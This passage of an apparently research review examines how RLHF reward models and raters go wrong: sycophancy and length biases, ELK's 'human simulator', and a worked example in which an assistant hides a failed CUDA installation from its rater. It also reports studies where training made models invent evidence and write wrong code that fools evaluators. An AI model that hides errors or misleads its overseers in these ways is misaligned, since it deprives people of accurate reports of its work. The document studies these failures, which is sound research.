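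A language model writes these versions, and it usually changes more than the researcher wanted. While adding praise, it may also fix the grammar or drop a caveat. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that such side effects can badly bias the result, and proposed rewriting twice. The language model adds the trait to the original answer, then removes it from that rewrite. The researcher compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so side effects common to both tend to cancel out.

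Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each trait. They tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human verdict. For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the reward of the version with more of the trait minus the reward of the other version. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the trait, and 0 if not. The two measures are then

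skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

where 1[Δsᵢ > 0] equals 1 when the reward difference is positive and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the model favours the trait, and comparing it with the same figure for people shows over-preference. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority choose differently.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They favoured the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7%. They favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. Averaged across the five traits, having more of a trait correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

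The results for sycophancy were different. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, while the commercial language models chose it 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with one of these language models could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

Reward models and people can have equal totals and still disagree about individual answers. The reward models' miscalibration on sycophancy was 40.6%, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. But people also disagreed with one another. The published agreement rate for this trait, 74.1%, implies that all three people agreed on only about 22% of the pairs with a majority verdict. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because people could also declare a tie. These pairs are therefore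 weak evidence of which flattering answers people like. The same calculation gives 57% for vagueness, so that result is more reliable, even though the three judges for that trait were the researchers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these tastes in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time, so the reward models may have turned a slight preference into a much stronger one. But different people rated the training data and the test pairs, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

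Further training on pairs whose rejected answer had been made worse in one of these ways reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Miscalibration on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but that change is well within the margin of error for 100 pairs.

Paired tests cover only the traits that researchers think of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search by generating candidate explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs. To find possible biases, it keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and the explanation passes a counterfactual test in both directions. Another language model then merges and filters the remaining explanations, so the final list depends partly on that model.

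### Letting people correct the inference

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would suggest that the student chose Brown because it comes before Penn State alphabetically. A standard Bradley–Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. A person who has just made a choice can often say what a model got wrong about it.

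The method starts with a collection of options in one domain, such as films, and needs no ratings at this stage. For a sample of pairs, a language model lists reasons for choosing either option, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth. It also judges which film in a pair has more of each dimension. A Bradley–Terry model turns those judgments into scores, and a regression finds the direction in an embedding space that best predicts each dimension's scores. When a person later chooses between films, the preference model uses only these few dimensions to explain the choices, instead of all 4,096 numbers in the embedding.

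After each choice, the person sees three sentences stating what the model would infer, for instance that they love emotionally rich films. Depending on the version of the experiment, they can delete a sentence or change its strength on a five-level scale that runs from "skip" to "love". The program averages these responses into a vector θ̄, with one number per dimension. It then finds the preference weights θ that minimize

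−Σ log σ(u · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where u is the chosen option's position on the dimensions minus the rejected option's. The sum over choices is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards what the person said.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two pre-registered experiments, in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points on the dilemmas and 6.8 on films. They also did at least as well as the directions along which the options varied most, a tougher comparison. On the dilemmas, people's corrections added another 4.5 points when they could delete sentences and 2.3 when they could adjust them.

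On films, adjusting the sentences added 2.6 points, but deleting them did not help. People in the deletion group still preferred the summary of their tastes with their corrections, and rated its predictions as more accurate. A description of someone's taste can evidently sound right to that person without predicting their choices any better, so a rater's approval is weak evidence that a description is true.

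Nobody has yet tested the method with people on chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with roughly 15–17% in the other domains. The same language model supplied the reasons, named the dimensions and judged the options. If it never listed "confirms what the patient already believes" as a reason for choosing a flu answer, raters would see no sentence about it to correct.

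### Tastes that predate the raters

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so some of its tastes may come from that model rather than from the ratings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a way to look for such tastes, in which a reward model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the reply to a question. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

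*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 54 versions of the question and ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

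Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. Both learned from the same choices, so raters can't explain a difference between them. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. Eliminating most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. A Llama and Gemma pair from other researchers differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

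The experiment used mostly one-word replies and didn't test whether a taste for agreement carries over in the same way. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence from full answers. It found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, and that differences in training data don't account for this.

What a reward model learns from preference data also depends on how it computes the reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that have a separate output layer with ones that compute the reward from a ratio of probabilities, as in DPO. When both were trained on the same data with the same loss, the DPO kind relied more on the exact words of an answer. Raising the reward for one answer could leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. A DPO reward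 model might therefore reward one correction of the flu patient's mistake but not another with the same meaning, even if raters would have liked both equally.

A taste found in a reward model is only indirect evidence about its raters. Training a second reward model on the same choices, but starting from a different base model, gives a partial check, since any disagreement between the two must come from something other than the raters' choices. But if both base models learned a taste from similar pretraining text, it would still look like the raters' own.

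### From a reward to a rater

The *From Weights to Words* method also produces a short portrait of the typical person at each end of a dimension, such as "Someone who values personal space and discretion." A language model wrote this sentence to illustrate a direction in the embedding space of a separate text encoder, so it isn't a picture of a rater found inside a policy. Movva and colleagues also analysed embeddings of the answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared scores and verdicts, so none of the three studies examined a policy's activations.

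Their results therefore concern assumptions in behaviour. A reward model that scores vague answers above specific ones behaves as if raters liked vagueness, and a policy optimized against it will tend to become vaguer. We can't tell from the scores whether that policy would also internally represent a rater who likes vagueness.

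## What raters know, and the errors they cannot see

A rater's choice depends on what she believes about an answer as well as what she likes. Someone who values accuracy above everything will still choose the letter asking for antibiotics if she thinks antibiotics cure flu. Training on her choices could produce a model that reports what is true or one that reports what she would believe, and the two give the same answers as long as she is right.

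### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the classic statement of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The footage looks the same either way. But the predictor could only predict the false picture by taking the tampering into account, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere inside it.

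Christiano and colleagues ask how to get that information out. The obvious method is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People supply the training answers for simple cases where they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from only the footage and the actions, and gives that answer. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

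Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 950. If the labels contain no mistakes, both match all of them, and training could produce either. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would find the translator, since the predictor has already worked out the facts. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their argument shows that a human simulator is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

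The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea for ruling out a simulator. Because a simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out, training could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the footage, which makes its answers more varied but no more truthful.

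A human simulator would contain a model of how its raters reason and would run that model to get its answers. A chatbot can repeat a popular medical mistake without having such a model.

### Rewarding what the rater thinks happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters with a limited view, without assuming anything about the model's internals. Let s be everything that happens during a task, and let G(s) be how good that is by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only part of it, o, and gives each possible course of events a probability B(s | o). What the rater sees therefore looks as good as the average over those possibilities:

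V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all s

The rater then chooses between o and o′ according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of the reward:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′)))

where β measures how consistently the rater picks the better-looking option. Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of s itself. With unlimited comparisons it learns how good each course of events looks, and it trains the policy to maximize the average of that, which the paper calls J_obs, instead of the average true value, J. The formula thus assumes that raters see everything that matters. The paper's analysis also covers DPO.

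Raters with a limited view can overestimate a policy or underestimate it. For each course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy more on average, and it looks better to them than the reference policy does.
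- In overjustification, raters underestimate the policy less on average, but its true value is lower.

"Deceptive" here doesn't imply intent to deceive. Overjustification is the less familiar failure. The paper illustrates it with a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

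The main theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best. If neither policy is best by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

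The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes RLHF with unlimited comparisons from a single rater who has fixed preferences and chooses by the formula above. It places no restriction on the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call their model of the rater optimistic, since real people are less consistent. The problem would disappear, though, if the rater were an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves, because such a rater could work out the policy's average value without looking at its output.

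### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that the log shows any error, or add an instruction that hides errors. It earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails and 1 more if it hides the failure, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

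Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. The rater's expected value for the log is therefore −2.

| What happens | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both install | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
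| CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

A policy that shows errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater estimates it correctly. A policy that hides errors has a lower true value, 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the rater estimates it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and already suspects the assistant of hiding them. RLHF stops favoring that policy only when the rater, on seeing a log that mentions just the driver, is more than 83% sure that it conceals a failure.

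Greater suspicion can cause overjustification instead. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But the rater values stopping at only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, and values an open attempt to install CUDA at its true expected worth of −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a log that may conceal one.

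The same calculation applies to a chatbot's answer if the rater can't tell whether a claim is true. A rater who can't check a dosage has to guess, and may prefer a wrong figure to an answer that expresses uncertainty. Assertive wording can hide an error much as the instruction hides the failed installation.

### When a developer can correct for the limited view

A developer who knew exactly what raters saw and believed could replace the standard formula with the correct one. An unlimited number of the raters' choices would then reveal V, up to a constant. The developer would still have to work backwards from V to G by solving a set of equations, with one equation for each thing the rater might see and one unknown for each thing that might have happened. Usually there are too few equations. It helps if the value of a course of events is the sum of the values of its steps, because the same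 steps appear in many courses of events.

Call a pattern of changes to G invisible if, under the rater's beliefs, it averages out to zero whatever the rater sees. Lang and colleagues proved that the choices determine G up to a constant if and only if changing the values of individual steps cannot produce any invisible pattern other than zero. In the paper's notation, the condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B represents the rater's beliefs and Γ adds up the values of the steps.

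The CUDA example fails this test. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant used the instruction that hides errors, so a developer can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks them equally likely, values of 30 for success with the instruction and −10 for success without it fit the choices as well as the true values of 10 and 10. A developer who learned the incorrect values would train the policy to hide errors, despite having modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

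In another example the correction works. An assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the NumPy installation reports errors but not success. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points more than not trying. A rater who sees no message about NumPy thinks there's only a 10% chance that the assistant installed it, and so values the silent log at only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points more than not trying. Not trying consists of steps that also occur elsewhere, so a developer can infer its value from other logs. If the developer also knows the 10% figure, they can recover the true difference by computing 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Standard RLHF would treat 0.5 as the true difference, and could train the assistant to print a long record of its success that the rater doesn't want to read.

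Lang and colleagues simulated four such settings, and standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. RLHF that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though one of these successes was luck, because several value functions still fitted the rater's choices. In the fourth setting, the policy kept hiding errors. The researchers also proved that when the choices determine G, slightly wrong assumptions about the rater's beliefs lead to only slightly wrong values.

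No developer could write down a probability for everything a rater imagines might have happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace those probabilities with a short list of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. The true value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the rater cares about it, and the rater's feedback is the same sum calculated with the strengths the rater believes are present. This model also covers raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone checking a difficult proof.

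Their example is an early experiment in which people watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. If the developer knows what the viewers believed, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, and training can reward real grasps. In the flu case, a rater who praises the antibiotics letter for its accuracy would count as valuing accuracy, not antibiotics.

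The correction works if raters' beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that actually occur. Suppose a rater believes that courteous answers are always accurate and curt ones never are. Her ratings show how much she values courtesy and accuracy together, but however many she gives, the developer can't tell how much she values each. The developer would need her ratings of some answers that she believed were courteous but wrong. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate raters' features, but their paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to others.

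### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

These results show what a model would learn from RLHF under ideal conditions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real people become worse at spotting a model's errors after the model is trained with RLHF.

In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.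 These evaluators measured the effect of training but didn't supply its rewards.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy against two reward models, one built from people's earlier judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other from general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). For programming, they used a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, mostly simple ones, and the rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

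After training, the policies were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The table shows how training changed the approval rate, the rate at which people misjudged answers, and the false positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and grader | Approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgments | False positives |
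|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract lists increases in the false positive rate of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points. In relative terms, the rates rose by about 60%.

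People used their full three minutes on the reading task whether or not the model had been trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of them and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

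When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports their view that flaws in the graders caused the problem. All of this evidence is about behaviour and doesn't show what the models represent internally.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the story it was about, so they had no good way to tell a true claim about the story from a false one. The policy saw only the beginning of the story. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the cut had made about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. On those questions, the policy could do little except guess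 and argue well. When the researchers reproduced the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and they also had the policy reason before answering. Training raised the policy's accuracy to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

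In a further run, Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again while keeping the new language model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall while the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly. It doesn't by itself explain the original decline, which may also have depended on the older language model or the original prompts.

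In their reply, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed graders as part of the design. People with little time can't check a long article against every answer, they argued, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. They had not told the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or deliberately rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that developers without the computing power of the largest companies may have to do the same. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

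The reply justifies giving the grader less information than an ideal judge would have. It is less convincing about the policy, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold most of the story from the model that answers the question. The reward model also had less information than the human evaluators it stood in for, who at least had the passage in the study.

Wen and colleagues showed that a policy trained against a grader with little information can become more convincing to people who have more. Their reading results do not show that this happens when the policy and the grader both have the text they need. Chandna and colleagues showed that accuracy can improve a great deal in that case, but they did not repeat the human study. Their policy still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would find those errors easier or harder to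 spot.

The criticism applies less strongly to the programming result. About a third of the task descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly this experiment shows that standard training with paid raters does so.

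### Experts and checking tools

One response is to hire raters who know more. Wen and colleagues chose experienced people for both tasks, so their study can't show how much expertise helps. Hiring experts is also difficult. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with a background in English language reached 80.8%. The paper attributes the crowdworkers' results to the recruitment platform, which had not made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A developer who recruits "experts" by asking people to tick a box could run into the same problem, though the study's task wasn't rating chatbots.

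Even experts disagree on some questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts each make 1,050 judgments of conversations. One was a professor who had led hundreds of workshops on the subject. The experts mostly agreed, but not always, so the study used agreement among them as the standard for crowdworkers and language models instead of treating their judgments as the truth.

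Another response is to give ordinary raters better tools. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers who could search the web checked whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, measured against labels from more careful human raters. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this only to 80.6%. Each sentence had between five and six judgments on average. A majority of five such workers would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the errors clustered on the same sentences.

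An AI system that searched the web and rated the same sentences was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the people the AI's search results and the evidence it selected raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

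When Jain and colleagues showed people only the AI's evidence, it helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and tools that gave a verdict made them worse. If a developer trained a policy on judgments made with such a tool, raters who deferred to its verdicts would pass its mistakes on to the policy.

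Raters punish some errors without help if the errors are visible on the page. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions marked down those whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. They also preferred fewer citations in total, though from more varied sources. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied people comparing chatbots that search the web, found instead that its users favoured answers with more citations. Anyone who compares the text with the reference list can see a mismatch, but checking whether a cited page supports the claim requires opening it, and raters who could do that may not bother.

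## How much of an answer raters read

An error in the last paragraph of an answer lowers its rating only if the rater reads that far. Preference data don't record how far raters read, but de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked this through raters' mouse movements in *Tracing How Annotators Think*.

### Watching raters read

The researchers blurred the prompt and both answers, so raters could read only the text under the mouse pointer. They used 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and three people judged each pair. The 300 raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and earned $3 each for a tutorial and ten pairs. A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

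Raters re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. They went back to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. They returned to the prompt about as often as to the rejected answer, although the paper's abstract describes returns to the prompt as rare. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm the decision.

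Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in the ones they chose. The skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, especially rejected ones, so de Langis and colleagues infer that raters often decide before they finish reading. By a broader measure, the pointer rested on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. That measure overstates the skipping, since readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the".

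The raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). But raters who agreed read 58% of the words and raters who disagreed read 57%, a difference well within chance.

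De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make judgments worse. The evidence is weak, because raters who skip the same error can still agree. A better test would be to put the same error early in some answers and late in others, then compare how often raters catch it in each position.

The study can't show how professional raters read. Its participants judged ten pairs in a single session, which reveals little about how someone reads the hundredth pair of a shift, or how someone reads after months of training and with a quota to meet. The answers also averaged under 150 words, while the Google raters described earlier judged answers of about 500. The blurring may also have changed how people read. In a pilot survey, some participants complained that it slowed them down, and others said it helped them concentrate.

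### When enough raters check

Suppose raters compare two answers to the flu question. One explains in a short paragraph that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The other is longer, with headings and bold type, and recommends antibiotics near the end. Raters who check the answers prefer the correct one 95% of the time. Raters who don't check are swayed by appearances and prefer it only 35% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the share of raters who check. If that share is q, then

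P(correct answer preferred) = 0.95q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.6q

The correct answer wins more than half the comparisons only if q is above 25%. The reward gap is the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's.

| Raters who check | Correct answer preferred | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 30% | 53% | +0.12 |
| 100% | 95% | +2.94 |

At 20%, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer slightly higher, even if every rater wants correct answers. Taking the majority verdict of three raters widens the gap to −0.18, because the correct answer then wins only 45.5% of the time.

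The share of raters who must check the answers depends on how the others choose. If the others chose at random, they would pick the correct answer half the time, and even a few careful raters would be enough to give it a majority. If appearances misled the others into picking the correct answer only 20% of the time, 40% of raters would have to check. Inattention therefore weakens the training signal, but reverses it only when something raters can see at a glance favours the wrong answer.

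### Length and formatting

Raters can see which of two answers is longer, or has headings and bullet points, without reading either. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'. This is consistent with the crowdworkers missing the errors, through haste or ignorance, rather than noticing and forgiving them.

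People's preference for length is usually small. In a dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no discernible difference in length when people compared answers of at most 128 tokens, though answers that short can't differ much in length.

Reward models can turn a small preference into a strong one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets and used each to train a policy. They then repeated the policy training with a rule in place of the reward model, which scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The last two columns of the table show how often the resulting policies' answers beat those of the SFT model they started from.

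| Dataset and source of choices | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD, artificial preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

On the WebGPT dataset, training with the reward model increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. They traced the problem to how the reward models learned. The models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs of answers, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

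The win rates should be treated with some caution, because language models chose the winners in place of people and may themselves favour long answers. Length can't fully explain the results, though, and training on it evidently changed something else about the answers too. On WebGPT, training with the length rule produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%.

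*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the pairs for the mouse-tracking study, but nobody has shown that raters' skimming caused the correlation.

Formatting is different because people seem to like it. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models favored the list version in 89.5% of controlled pairs, and the people who judged those pairs chose it about as often. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model's preference for lists is a mistake. Such preferences are also easy to introduce by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a significant format bias can result when less than 1% of the training data is biased.

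### The case for longer answers

Longer answers may win mainly because they usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* from tests with GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy, and answers padded with unrelated details also lost.

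GPT-4 isn't a human rater, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired tests usually disliked padding too. So when people prefer longer answers in ordinary data, it's probably in good part because those answers contain more information.

This doesn't rule out skimming as a cause. Hu and colleagues measure information by statistical unpredictability, so a false detail can count as much as a true one. A rater who sees five specific reasons to take antibiotics may reward the detail without checking any of the reasons. The flu answer with the error near the end could win this way, even though it isn't padded.

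### Correcting for length

In 2024 the organization behind Chatbot Arena added "style control" to its rankings, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. Each chatbot has a strength β, which the Bradley–Terry formula estimates from visitors' votes. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalized, so 20 tokens against 40 is a large difference and 500 against 520 is a small one. The coefficient γ, estimated from the same votes, was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win about 56% of the time. Before LMSYS included length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference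 for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. LMSYS warns that the data are observational. If an answer is longer and better because it explains its reasoning, style control may take away credit it deserves.

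*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment to a language model's judgments, estimating which answer the model would have chosen had both been the same length. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Those rankings did not yet use style control, so the higher correlation shows that the model's judgments moved closer to people's, but not that either was free of bias toward longer answers.

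Adjusting a ranking doesn't change the chatbots themselves. To change what a policy learns, developers have to correct its training, and attempts to do this have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, the policy's answers became shorter and won 57% of comparisons with those from standard training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

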